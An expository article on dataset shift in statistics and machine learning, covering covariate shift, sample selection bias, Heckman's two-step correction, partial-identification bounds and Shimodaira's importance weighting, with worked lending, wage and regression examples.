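# Covariate shift and sample selection bias: the statistical account of dataset shift

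## What does it mean for training and test data to differ?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a statistical model and the data it is later applied to. It can arise when a bank fits a credit model to its past customers and then uses it to score people who have never been customers, or when new kinds of spam reach a filter that took years to build. In the 1970s, economists worked on one form of the problem, in which a sample leaves out part of the population. Statisticians took up another form around 2000, and in 2009 machine learning researchers grouped these and related problems under one name in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues.

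### Inputs, labels and risk

A prediction problem has inputs and labels. The input, x, is everything the model receives about a case: for a loan applicant, perhaps income, age and credit history. The label, y, is what the model should predict, here whether the applicant repays. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair of input and label. The marginal distribution p(x) gives the probability of each input whatever its label, and p(y) does the same for labels. The conditional distribution p(y|x) gives the probability of each label among cases that share an input, for instance the share of repayers among applicants with a certain income. The joint distribution splits into a conditional and a marginal in two ways:

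p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Two applicants with identical forms may behave differently, so p(y|x) generally assigns probability to more than one outcome. Some theoretical work simplifies this by assuming one correct label for each input. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) drops that assumption to allow for noisy labels and unrecorded causes.

A model f takes an input and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function l(f(x), y) puts a price on each mistake, and the usual one in classification charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution:

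R(f) = E[ l(f(x), y) ]

Here E is the expected value under p(x, y). With the 0–1 loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer. We cannot compute the risk directly because we don't know p(x, y). Training instead uses the average loss over n examples, (1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and picks the model that minimizes it from some family of models.

The sample average is a good stand-in for the risk if the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will meet in use. For any fixed model, the average then approaches the risk as n grows. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, counted this among the most common assumptions in the design of learning algorithms, and one that many real applications violate. If the training distribution, p_train, differs from the distribution in use, p_test, the sample average still converges, but to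 the risk under p_train. More data from p_train makes the estimate of that risk more precise but does not correct for the difference between the distributions.

### How cases get into the sample

One way for the two distributions to come apart is for some cases to have a better chance than others of entering the training sample. Zadrozny described this by attaching to every case in the population a selection variable s, equal to 1 if the case enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The model learns from cases with s = 1 and then has to serve everyone. Bayes' rule connects the two populations:

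p(x, y | s = 1) = p(x, y) × p(s = 1 | x, y) / p(s = 1)

If selection does not depend on x or y, the fraction on the right equals 1. The training data are then a random sample of the population, and the only effect of selection is to make estimates less precise.

Selection may instead depend on x alone, so that p(s = 1 | x, y) = p(s = 1 | x). The mix of inputs in the sample then changes. The labels at a given input do not, because the selection probability cancels. By Bayes' rule, p(y | x, s = 1) equals p(y|x) multiplied by the ratio of p(s = 1 | x, y) to p(s = 1 | x). Those two probabilities are the same here, so the ratio is 1 and the sample has the same p(y|x) as the population.

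This is covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input). *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, by Fan, Davidson and colleagues, gives the example of a firm that mails an offer to some of its customers and uses their replies to learn whom to approach next. The firm chose the recipients before anyone replied, using what it knew about them, so its choice can be related to their replies only through those known characteristics.

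If selection depends on y even among cases with the same x, p(y|x) in the sample differs from p(y|x) in the population. Fan and colleagues give the example of an income survey that people with high incomes are less inclined to answer. The economist James Heckman devised a correction for this kind of selection in the 1970s. Researchers use the term "sample selection bias" differently. Zadrozny applied it mainly to selection on x, while Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, reserved it for selection that depends on y and called the rest covariate shift.

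Statisticians who study missing data call labels missing completely at random when selection depends on neither x nor y, missing at random when it depends on x alone, and not missing at random when it depends on y as well. The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, since it applies even when a bank turns down every applicant under 25. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), a study of Japanese labour data, equates the covariate shift assumption with missing at random. The match is close but not exact. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) points out that covariate shift can model any selection on x, but some covariate shifts could not have come from selection. Selection only removes cases from a population, so it cannot give the training data a kind of input that the test population lacks,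 whereas change over time can.

### A lending example

Suppose 300 people from group A and 300 from group B apply for a loan, and 90% of group A and 60% of group B would repay. The input x is the group and the label y is repayment. The lender learns only from the loans it grants. The table shows the number of loans repaid out of the number granted under two rules for granting loans.

| | All applicants | All of A, a third of B | All repayers, half the defaulters |
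|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 270 of 300 (90%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 270 of 285 (94.7%) |
| Group B | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 180 of 240 (75%) |
| Together | 450 of 600 (75%) | 330 of 400 (82.5%) | 450 of 525 (85.7%) |

Under the group rule (all of A, a third of B at random), the repayment rate within each group stays the same, but the overall rate rises from 75% to 82.5% because group A now makes up three quarters of the sample instead of half. The selection therefore biases estimates for the whole population but not those within each group, a distinction that *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) draws for the prevalence of an infection. The selection also makes a crude model that predicts repayment for everybody look better than it is, since the model is wrong about 25% of applicants but only 17.5% of the sample. Zadrozny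 argued on similar grounds that correcting the evaluation of a classifier is more important than correcting its training. In this example, the lender knows that the groups are equally large, so it can correct the overall rate by averaging 90% and 60% to get 75%. Importance weights, which count under-represented inputs more heavily, generalise this step.

A loan officer could produce the same result as the outcome rule (all repayers, half the defaulters) by spotting half of the future defaulters from something that is not on the form. This rule changes the repayment rates themselves, to 94.7% and 75%. Their average is about 84.9%, which is far from the true rate.

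Selection depends on y, given x, only if repayers and defaulters in the same group have different chances of getting in. Under the group rule their chances are the same within each group, even though the rule admits 73% of all repayers and 47% of all defaulters. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 of the borrowers default. Bücker treats the selection as dependent on repayment "by construction", because the bank declined the people it thought likeliest to default. That reason is not enough to show dependence. The bank decided with a scorecard of 13 recorded characteristics, and if nothing else entered the decision, selection depended on x alone, however well the scorecard predicted default. An earlier analysis of the same records did estimate some further dependence on repayment,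 but it relied on the number of months an applicant had spent at the current address, and Bücker's own check found that this variable barely predicts who repays.

We cannot settle such a question from the accepted loans alone. In the outcome rule's sample, group A received 285 loans and repaid 270, and group B received 240 and repaid 180. Suppose instead that the true repayment rates in the population were 94.7% for A and 75% for B, and that a lender accepted 95% of A and 80% of B at random. That lender would have the same records, but its selection would depend on x alone. Lenders usually keep the forms of the applicants they reject, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues noted, so they can see how p(x) differs between accepted and rejected applicants, but not how the rejected applicants would have repaid.

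A lender can find out by granting some loans at random, but this is expensive and therefore rare. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses such data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Of 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind, compared with 66% of 1,967 it accepted at random. The gap is large, but it doesn't show which kind of selection produced it, because both rules in the table make average repayment look better than it is. Kozodoi and colleagues thought it infeasible to estimate how strongly selection depended on repayment itself. They leaned towards selection on the recorded inputs, partly because Monedo had fully automated its approvals.

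Even when selection depends only on x, the cancellation requires p(s = 1 | x) to be greater than zero, a condition called overlap. A lender that accepts nobody from group B still has an accurate rate for group A but none for group B. Bücker also examined the American platform Lending Club, which in 2014 funded 223,102 of about 1.84 million applications. The lowest credit score it funded was 662, and 66% of the declined applications had lower scores, so any prediction of repayment for those applicants is an extrapolation.

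### Naming the change

Selection is one of several causes of dataset shift. Types of shift are named only for which parts of the joint distribution changed, not for what caused the change.

Covariate shift means that p(x) changes between training and test data while p(y|x) stays the same. In Storkey's example of predicting lung cancer risk from a person's smoking habits, a public smoking ban changes the population's habits but not the risk associated with any particular habit.

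In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, the share of spam in the mail may rise while spam and ordinary mail each keep their typical wording. The 2009 volume calls this prior probability shift and lists more types of shift than are listed here.

Conditional shift means any change in p(y|x). Many authors call it concept shift or concept drift, often with the added requirement that p(x) stay fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting news into "local" and "world". The articles can be the same in training and in use, but which of them are local depends on where the newspaper is. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University use the example of Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches and stopped working once the relation between searches and illness changed.

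These categories overlap. The outcome rule in the lending example is a label shift because group A makes up 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters both before and after selection, while the overall share of repayers rises from 75% to 85.7%. It is also a conditional shift, because the repayment rate in each group changed. Label shifts are generally conditional shifts too, except in special cases such as an input that carries no information about the label.

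The type of shift can also depend on which columns the lender keeps. Suppose it deletes the group and records only whether an applicant lives in town or in the country. Four fifths of group A and one fifth of group B live in town, and within each group townspeople and country people repay at the same rate. Among all 600 applicants, 84% of townspeople and 66% of country people repay. If the lender selects by group as before, the rates among accepted applicants become 87.7% and 72.9%. The selection was a pure covariate shift when the group was recorded, but it is a conditional shift when only residence is recorded.

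*When Shift Happens* (2025) treats this as the normal case. In its account, shifts usually begin with a change in some unrecorded variable that affects x, y or both, and depending on how it does so, p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) may all change at once. To guard against unrecorded influences, Zadrozny advised including among the inputs everything that influenced selection, even if it doesn't help predict the label. In a medical dataset, that means the facts doctors used to decide whom to treat. Lenders cannot always do this. Kozodoi and colleagues mention privacy rules that require a company to stop using a feature its earlier scorecard relied on. Past decisions that depended only on recorded inputs then depend partly on one that the new model cannot use.

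## How did economists correct for a sample selected on its outcome?

Labour economists met this problem when they tried to estimate what women could earn. Surveys record a wage only for people who have a job. In the standard account, a woman takes a job if the wage offered exceeds her reservation wage, the lowest she would accept. Whether a wage offer appears in the data therefore depends partly on the offer itself. Reuben Gronau and H. Gregg Lewis wrote about this in 1974, and in the same year James Heckman fitted a joint model of wages, reservation wages and hours of work.

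Selection on the outcome can distort the estimated effect of an input as well as the average. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, illustrate this with the American income-support experiments of the 1970s, which enrolled only low-income families. Suppose someone uses such a sample, cut off at $15,000, to estimate how education affects income. The cut-off removes many people with a lot of schooling but few with little. The highly educated people who remain earn unusually little for their education, so the fitted line is too flat. With several inputs, selection can push a coefficient in either direction.

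### The outcome and selection equations

Heckman's model has one equation for the outcome and one for entry into the sample:

y* = xβ + u

s = 1 if z + v > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

y* is the logarithm of the wage a woman could earn, x contains recorded characteristics such as education and experience, and β contains their effects. The error u covers everything else that affects her wage. The selection index z is a weighted sum of the recorded characteristics that affect whether she works, such as how many young children she has, and v covers the unrecorded influences on that decision. We see y* only if s = 1.

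An ordinary regression on working women gives the right β if u averages zero among them whatever their characteristics. But a woman works only if v is greater than −z, so those with a low index work only if their v is high. If u and v are correlated, a high v also tells us something about u. Heckman assumed that the two errors are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and that v has standard deviation 1 and u has standard deviation σ. The average of u at a given v is then ρσv, a straight line. What remains is the average of v among women who work. Writing φ for the standard normal density and Φ for its cumulative distribution, so that Φ(z) is the probability of working:

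E[v | v > −z] = (1/Φ(z)) ∫ t φ(t) dt, from t = −z to infinity, = φ(z)/Φ(z) = λ(z)

The integral equals φ(z) because the derivative of −φ(t) is tφ(t). Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. Multiplying by ρσ gives the average wage in the selected sample:

E[y* | x, z, s = 1] = xβ + ρσλ(z)

A regression of wages on x alone leaves out the last term, so the coefficient on any characteristic correlated with λ includes part of that term's effect. For this reason Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection bias as a form of omitted-variable bias.

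The term grows as selection removes a larger share of women. λ is 0.06 at z = 2, where 98% of women work, 0.80 at z = 0, where half do, and 2.37 at z = −2, where 2% do. If everyone had the same z, λ would be constant and only the intercept would be wrong.

### Variables that only seem to matter

In 1976 Heckman pointed out that a variable that does not belong in the wage equation can look statistically significant in a selected sample. In his example, having young children affects whether a woman works but not the wages she is offered. Suppose ρ is 0.5, σ is 1, and the index is 1 for women without young children and −1 for mothers of young children. Then 84% of the first group and 16% of the second have jobs.

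| | No young children | Young children |
|---|---|---|
| Selection index z | 1 | −1 |
| Share working, Φ(z) | 84% | 16% |
| Inverse Mills ratio, λ(z) | 0.288 | 1.525 |
| Average wage error among workers, ρσλ(z) | 0.144 | 0.763 |

Working mothers earn 0.62 more on the log scale than other working women, although mothers and other women receive the same wage offers on average. A larger sample would only make this gap more statistically significant. Because the gap is real among workers, motherhood helps predict the wages of working women outside the sample. The same model would be wrong about the offers open to women in general.

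The sign of the gap depends on the correlation ρ. If ρ were −0.5, working mothers would earn 0.62 less. This is possible in Heckman's model because the decision to work depends on the offer minus the reservation wage. If women with unusually good offers have even higher reservation wages, those who work are the ones with poorer offers. Heckman therefore warned that lower wages among working mothers are not enough to show that employers discriminate against them. He gave the same warning to economists who use children as a stand-in for lower work experience and conclude that less experience means lower wages.

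He also suggested using the effect to detect selection. If a variable that should be irrelevant appears to explain wages, selection may be the reason. But the economist has to know beforehand that the variable is irrelevant, since a real effect of children on wages could produce the same gap in recorded wages.

### The two-step estimator

If λ is a missing variable, a natural remedy is to estimate it and put it in. Heckman's estimator does so in two steps:

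1. Take all the women, working or not, and fit a probit regression of s on their characteristics. A probit regression sets the probability of working to Φ(z) and finds the weights in z that make the observed pattern of employment most likely. Use these weights to compute λ(z) for each working woman.
2. Regress the wages of the working women on x and λ by ordinary least squares. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the coefficients on x estimate β.

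The first step needs the characteristics of people outside the sample. A lender has these if it keeps rejected applicants' forms, but someone who receives only the records of granted loans does not. The second step needs its own formula for standard errors, because λ is an estimate and the spread of the remaining error changes with z.

Heckman tried the method on a national survey of women aged 30 to 44, interviewed in 1967. After exclusions he had 2,253 white married women, of whom 701 worked. Each child under six lowered the selection index by about 0.45, a large and clear effect. In the wage equation, however, the coefficient on λ was not significantly different from zero, and correcting for selection raised the estimated return to a year of education only from 6.8% to 6.9%. Gronau, by contrast, had found significant selection in wages.

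In the equation for annual hours, λ was significant, but its coefficient was negative. Heckman's 1974 model assumed that hours were proportional to the difference between the wage a woman was offered and her reservation wage. Under that assumption, the coefficient is a standard deviation multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The correction's clearest finding in this application was therefore a fault in the economic model. Heckman concluded that the decision to work and the number of hours were less closely linked than the model required, and pointed to the fixed costs of working, in time and money.

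The two-step method was also much cheaper than fitting everything jointly by maximum likelihood, which chooses all the parameters at once to make the data as probable as possible. The two-step estimates cost $15 in computing, compared with $700 for maximum likelihood, and the two methods gave similar estimates for the wage equation. A coding error in the survey tapes had distorted the 1974 results by more than the difference between the methods, making a year of experience appear to raise wages by 4.8% instead of 2%.

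### What the correction depends on

The method relies on normal errors twice, for the straight-line relation between u and v and for the formula for λ. If either is wrong, the second step adds the wrong curve to the regression. Winship and Mare report several studies of the resulting bias in a simpler problem, estimating an average when values beyond some limit are missing. Arthur Goldberger found substantial bias even with errors from the logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal. Abbas Arabmazar and Peter Schmidt found little bias when 75% of the values were present, but substantial bias in almost all cases when fewer than half were present. Heckman had wages for 31% of the women in his sample. These results don't carry over exactly to a regression with a separate selection equation, but they give little reason to trust the normal formula when most of the sample is missing.

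Second, λ is close to a straight line over much of its range. At five evenly spaced values of z from −1 to 1, a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in λ. If a single characteristic determines both wages and employment, so that x and z are the same, only the remaining 1% distinguishes ρσλ(z) from xβ. If those five values are equally common among workers, adding λ makes the standard error on x roughly ten times as large. The 1% is curvature that comes from the normality assumption, and wages may also curve with x for reasons unrelated to selection.

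Economists therefore look for an exclusion restriction, a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Heckman's wage equation used young children as this variable. In the example above, employment rates imply that λ differs by 1.237 between the two groups, and observed wages differ by 0.62. If children have no direct effect on wages, dividing the wage difference by the λ difference gives the correct value, ρσ = 0.5. The correction thus relies on the same wage difference that would bias an ordinary regression. But if motherhood does lower wages, for instance by interrupting a career, that effect biases the estimate of ρσ and, through it, every other coefficient.

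*The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) surveyed simulation studies, in which the researcher generates the data and so knows the right answer. Puhani recommended checking for collinearity, meaning that the other inputs nearly duplicate λ, before choosing an estimator. Ordinary regression on the selected sample was the most robust of the simple methods when collinearity was severe, and full maximum likelihood did better than the two-step method when it was not. Ordinary regression ignores selection, but a stable estimate with some bias can be closer to the truth than a corrected one that varies widely from sample to sample.

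In the 1980s Robert LaLonde used real data to compare estimates of job training's effect on wages with the results of randomised experiments. According to Winship and Mare, Heckman's methods came closer to the experimental results than ordinary regression did. Their estimates were still often far off, and they changed with the choice of variables in the selection equation. LaLonde's samples were small, so his results are a reason for caution about the methods but don't settle how well they work.

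Without an exclusion restriction, researchers can fix ρ at several plausible values instead of estimating it, and report how the results change, as Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) recommend. In the example, selection accounts for a gap of 0.62 if ρ is 0.5, a gap of 0.31 if ρ is 0.25, and no gap if ρ is zero. Readers can then judge how strong the unrecorded selection would have to be to account for the whole finding.

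### Bounds instead of a correction

Manski (1989), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, went further and asked what the data can show without a model of selection. The average outcome at a given x combines those in the sample and those outside it:

E(y|x) = E(y|x, s = 1) P(s = 1|x) + E(y|x, s = 0) P(s = 0|x)

The records supply every term except E(y|x, s = 0), the average outcome among the people left out. If y has known limits, substituting each limit for the missing term gives a lower and an upper bound.

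The lender that granted loans to all repayers and half the defaulters approved 240 of 300 applications in group B, and 180 of those borrowers repaid. The repayment rate for the whole group must therefore lie between 60%, if none of the 60 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 80%, if all of them would have. The true rate is 60%, the lower bound. The range also includes 75%, which would be the right rate if the lender had rejected people at random within the group. The bounds widen as the lender accepts a smaller share of applicants. The German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants and saw 169 of them default could conclude only that between 1.7% and 60.8% of all applicants would have defaulted.

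Bounds of this kind don't work for the average wage, because wages have no natural upper limit, but they do work for the share of people whose wage offers are below some amount. *Debiased Inference for Bounding Wage Inequality with Many Controls* (Korobka and Semenova, 2026) sets out these bounds. If 60% of a group have jobs and half of those earn less than $20 an hour, then between 30% and 70% of the whole group have offers below $20. The bounds are 40 points apart because 40% of the group have no job. In a 2007 study of British wages, Richard Blundell and colleagues narrowed such bounds by assuming that workers' offers are generally at least as good as those of non-workers with the same characteristics. In this example, that assumption raises the lower bound from 30% to 50%. But it is wrong if ρ is negative, which means that the women with the poorer offers are the ones who work.

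Randomised experiments also need bounds. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (2026) examines a programme with 9,405 people assigned to it and 5,977 controls, and reports an average log wage of 1.92 among the programme's wage-earners and 1.88 among the controls'. This difference is not the programme's effect on wages, because the programme may also have changed who had a recorded wage. A method David Lee published in 2009 bounds the effect by assuming that a programme moves everyone's employment in the same direction. Suppose 50% of controls and 60% of programme members have a recorded wage. Under this assumption, one in six of the programme's wage-earners would have had no recorded wage without it. Dropping the highest-paid sixth and comparing the rest with the controls who have a recorded wage gives the lowest possible average effect on people who would have had a recorded wage either way. Dropping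 the lowest-paid sixth instead gives the highest.

### Estimates without an excluded variable

Much recent work tries to recover a single number with fewer assumptions than Heckman's. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, replace ρσλ(z) with an unknown smooth function of the probability of being in the sample. Suppose women aged 30 and women aged 50 are equally likely to work. The selection term is then the same for both groups, so subtracting one group's average wage from the other's cancels it and leaves the effect of age.

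This works only if the probability of working curves with age in a way that wages do not. If both rise steadily, no two ages share the same probability. With several inputs the condition is easier to meet, but it still fails when the probability depends on a single weighted sum of them. In effect, the curvature of the selection equation replaces the excluded variable, and the economist has to be right that the wage equation lacks that curvature. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026) also does without an excluded variable, for count outcomes, but relies on the nonlinearity of the normal correction itself.

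Kim and Lee tested their estimator on 1,000 simulated samples of 5,000 people, built so that Heckman's assumptions were false and their own were true. In one design, the typical error in a coefficient was 0.153 for ordinary regression, 0.224 for Heckman's model fitted by maximum likelihood, and 0.049 for their estimator. A correction based on false assumptions can therefore be less accurate than no correction, but the simulations don't show how often this happens in practice.

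They then estimated wage gaps in four American states from 2003 to 2016. The table gives the gaps in log points (one log point is roughly 1%). Its last row uses a method that Honoré and Hu proposed in *Selection Without Exclusion* (2020), which keeps Heckman's linear equations but drops the assumption of normality and gives only bounds.

| | Men and women, white | Men and women, Mexican-American | White and Mexican-American men | White and Mexican-American women |
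|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 20.9 | 19.3 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Heckman's model | 15.9 | 19.5 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Kim and Lee | 21.1 | 18.0 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Honoré and Hu | 17.9 to 21.4 | 14.5 to 21.9 | 10.3 to 11.4 | 6.6 to 8.9 |

For white workers, Heckman's model reduces the estimated gender gap by a quarter, which puts it outside Honoré and Hu's bounds. Kim and Lee's estimator leaves the gap almost unchanged. For the ethnic gap among men, Kim and Lee's estimate falls outside the bounds. Kim and Lee attribute this to strongly nonlinear selection, which they detected in every group and which the linear methods rule out. Nobody knows the true gaps, so the table shows only how much the estimates depend on the assumptions.

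The choice matters less in other data. *Does the Gender Wage Gap Originate at Labor Market Entry?* (Kim, 2026) covers 202,114 recent graduates in South Korea, of whom 127,628 had full-time jobs. Among graduates with similar characteristics and jobs, women earned about 3.3 log points less than men by ordinary regression, 2.8 by Heckman's model and 3.3 by Kim and Lee's. Selection was still present, since correcting for it cut the estimated premium for a medical or health degree from 14.3 to 11.0 log points. One likely reason the gender gap hardly moved is that 65% of the men and 61% of the women were employed, so λ was similar for both. The correction mattered much more in a sample that included older workers, among whom women's employment had fallen after marriage and childbirth. The corrected gap was 8% for workers aged 24 to 35 and 26% for those aged 24 to 55.

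### Why reweighting cannot replace the correction

Heckman's correction deals with selection on unrecorded causes of the outcome, which importance weights cannot do. If the two groups of women above are equally large, 84% of those who work have no young children, and the average wage error among workers is 0.24 instead of zero. Weighting the workers so that each group counts for half restores the population's mix but raises the average error to 0.45. This happens because the workers in each group still have better offers than the group as a whole, and the weights give more influence to workers with young children, for whom the difference is larger.

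If ρ is zero, the selection term vanishes and the workers in each group are representative of that group. Winship and Mare note that methods based on the probability of selection are then appropriate. Zadrozny mainly studied this case, in which the same weights give the correct average.

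## When does a change in the inputs alone harm a model?

If selection depends only on the inputs, a model that has learned p(y|x) correctly should work on any mix of them, so covariate shift may not need correcting. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" and showed that the need for a correction depends on whether the family of models contains the true relation between inputs and labels. If it does, the best course with plenty of data is to ignore the shift; otherwise, the training examples need to be weighted.

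### Weighting the training examples

The weights come from rewriting the test risk as an average over the training distribution. Under covariate shift both distributions share the same p(y|x), so

R_test(f) = ∫∫ l(f(x), y) p(y|x) p_test(x) dy dx

= ∫∫ l(f(x), y) p(y|x) [p_test(x)/p_train(x)] p_train(x) dy dx

= E_train[ w(x) l(f(x), y) ]

The second line multiplies and divides by p_train(x), which is possible only with overlap. The ratio in square brackets is the importance weight w(x). If p(y|x) had also changed, the formula would contain a ratio of conditional distributions, which we could not compute without labels from the test population. With covariate shift alone, the weighted average (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) estimates the test risk from training labels.

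The lender accepted all 300 applicants from group A and 100 of the 300 from group B. Group A makes up half of the applicants and three quarters of the sample, so its weight is 2/3, while group B's weight is 2. The crude model that predicts repayment for everybody is wrong about 30 accepted borrowers in group A and 40 in group B. Weighting corrects the model's error rate from 17.5% to (30 × 2/3 + 40 × 2)/400, or 25%, the true rate among all applicants.

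Survey statisticians had used such weights for decades. When the shift comes from selection on x, Bayes' rule gives w(x) = p(s = 1)/p(s = 1 | x), so each case is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the sample. In 1952, Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published an estimator of this kind, which divides each sampled value by its probability of inclusion. The weighting identity is also the basis of importance sampling, a simulation technique that estimates an average under one distribution using random draws from another. Shimodaira drew on both traditions, and wrote in the 2009 volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues that the weighting was not a main contribution of his paper.

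### Correct and misspecified models

Shimodaira studied maximum likelihood, which uses the loss −log p(y|x, θ) for a model with parameters θ. If the noise is normal with constant variance, this is equivalent to least squares.

Suppose first that the family contains the true relation, at some value θ*. At any single input, the expected loss of another value θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two conditional distributions, a measure of difference that is never negative. The average of this excess is therefore never negative for any mix of inputs, so θ* minimises the risk under both the training inputs and the test inputs, as Feng and Tian (2024) show in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides. Ordinary maximum likelihood approaches θ* as the data grow, provided that the training inputs vary enough to determine it. For example, a slope cannot be estimated from cases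 that all have the same x.

In a misspecified family, no single θ is best at every input. Minimizing overall loss reduces errors at common inputs even when this increases errors at rare ones. If different inputs become common, a different θ is best.

For example, suppose that y = x², the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the test inputs are uniform on [1/2, 1], and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. Over the training inputs, the covariance of x and x² and the variance of x are both 1/12, so the slope is 1 and the unweighted fit is x − 1/6. The importance weight is 2 above 1/2 and zero below it, so the weighted fit uses only the upper half of the data and gives the line 1.5x − 13/24. The table shows the average squared error of each line, and of a quadratic model, when there is no noise. The last column shows roughly how much noise of variance σ² adds to the test error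 when n is large.

| | Error on training inputs | Error on test inputs | Added test error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted line | 16/2880 | 16/2880 | 2σ²/n |
| Weighted line | 121/2880 | 1/2880 | 4σ²/n |
| Unweighted quadratic | 0 | 0 | 3σ²/n |
| Weighted quadratic | 0 | 0 | 6σ²/n |

The unweighted line has a test error of 1/180, sixteen times the weighted line's 1/2880. Its training error is also 1/180, so the shift did not make it less accurate. The harm is that a much better line existed for the test inputs, and comparing training and test error would not have revealed this. The weighted line is less accurate outside the test region. At x = 0, it predicts −0.54, while the true value is 0.

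The quadratic family contains x², so weighting has no benefit here. It would discard half of the examples and so double the effect of noise. Shimodaira proved more generally that, with a correct model and a large sample, equal weights give the best weighted likelihood estimate.

For the straight line, weighting reduces the error from the wrong shape by 15/2880 but adds about 2σ²/n of error from noise. It therefore lowers the total error only when n is more than about 384σ², which is about 96 examples if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With fewer examples, the unweighted line predicts better on the test inputs on average, even though weighting is meant to fit the line to those inputs.

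### Between no weights and full weights

Since full weights can be too noisy and equal weights too biased, Shimodaira proposed choosing something in between. He replaced w(x) with the flattened weight w(x)^a, where a lies between 0 and 1. Setting a = 0 gives every example the same weight and a = 1 gives the full importance weights. (Flattening does nothing in the example above, where the weights are either zero or a constant.)

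In the 2009 volume, Takafumi Kanamori and Shimodaira illustrate the method with a cubic curve, y = x³ − x, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The training inputs are normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the test inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the model is again a straight line. With unlimited data, the slope would be 0.5 for the unweighted line and −0.73 for the weighted line, so weighting changes the trend from rising to falling. The full weight is 2.75 at x = 0 and 0.011 at x = 1, a ratio of about 260 to 1.

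Choosing a requires an estimate of the test error for each candidate. Writing θ̂ₐ for the parameters fitted with weights w(x)^a, Shimodaira's information criterion is

IC(a) = −2 Σ w(xᵢ) log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ̂ₐ) + 2 tr(K H⁻¹)

The first term scores the fit with the full importance weights, whatever value of a was used to fit the model, because the aim is to estimate the loss on test inputs. This score is too favourable because it uses the same examples that produced θ̂ₐ, and the second term corrects for that. K is a matrix that measures how much the weighted gradients of the loss vary between examples, and H measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Without a shift, and with a correct model, tr(K H⁻¹) is the number of parameters, and the formula becomes Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. Shimodaira named this criterion and a Bayesian version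 of the argument as the focus of his paper.

For a sample of 100 from the cubic curve, the first term falls and the second rises as a increases, and their sum is lowest at a = 0.56. This value of a cuts the ratio of weights between x = 0 and x = 1 from 260 to about 22 and loses little accuracy. With unlimited data, the line fitted with these weights would have a slope of −0.59 and a squared error on the test inputs of about 0.006, compared with 0.004 for full weights and 0.20 for no weights.

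The criterion is an estimate and can pick a poor value of a, especially in a small sample. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, instead fit a linear model at each of eleven values of a from 0 to 1 and average the coefficients, choosing each fit's share to minimise an estimate of test error. They prove that with a misspecified model, the error of this average approaches that of the best possible mixture of the eleven fits. With a correct model, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the average towards the unweighted fit. In their simulations with a misspecified model, the unweighted fit did well when the sample was small and the noise large, and stronger weighting became more useful as the noise fell, as in the straight-line example.

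They also predicted American birth weights in 2024 from 2016 birth records, using facts about the mother and the pregnancy. The table shows how much each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each run, averaged over 1,000 runs, in units of 0.0001 kg².

| Training records | Average over exponents | No weights | Full weights | Shimodaira's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 103 | 112 | 142 | 127 |
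| 100 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 27.7 |
| 150 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 18.3 | 12.0 |
| 200 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 7.2 |

Averaging did best at every sample size and full weighting did worst. Shimodaira's criterion beat the unweighted fit only with 200 records. The choice of method hardly affected the predictions, though, because birth weights have a standard deviation of roughly half a kilogram, or a variance of 2,500 in the table's units. Zhang and colleagues also had to estimate the weights, and more than the inputs may have changed between 2016 and 2024.

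### Does a good enough model need weights?

Some contributors to the 2009 volume doubted that covariate shift was a problem for modelling at all. Storkey accepted that weighting can improve a straight line's predictions, but thought this amounted to a change of model, because the weighted line describes the data only in the region of the test inputs. Someone who thinks a straight line is adequate for whichever region matters could instead fit a curve made of many short lines to all the data. That model needs no weights, but most of the computation goes into pieces that nobody will use. Storkey therefore called the benefit of weighting computational, because it makes a simpler model sufficient.

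Storkey gave Gaussian processes as an example of a model that needs no correction. These flexible models assign probabilities to whole curves, and adding unlabelled inputs elsewhere does not change their prediction at a given input. Giving a training example less weight only makes such a model less certain. Storkey allowed one exception, when other sources have contaminated the training data and the form of the relation is well known only in the test region. In that case, he thought it sound to concentrate on that region.

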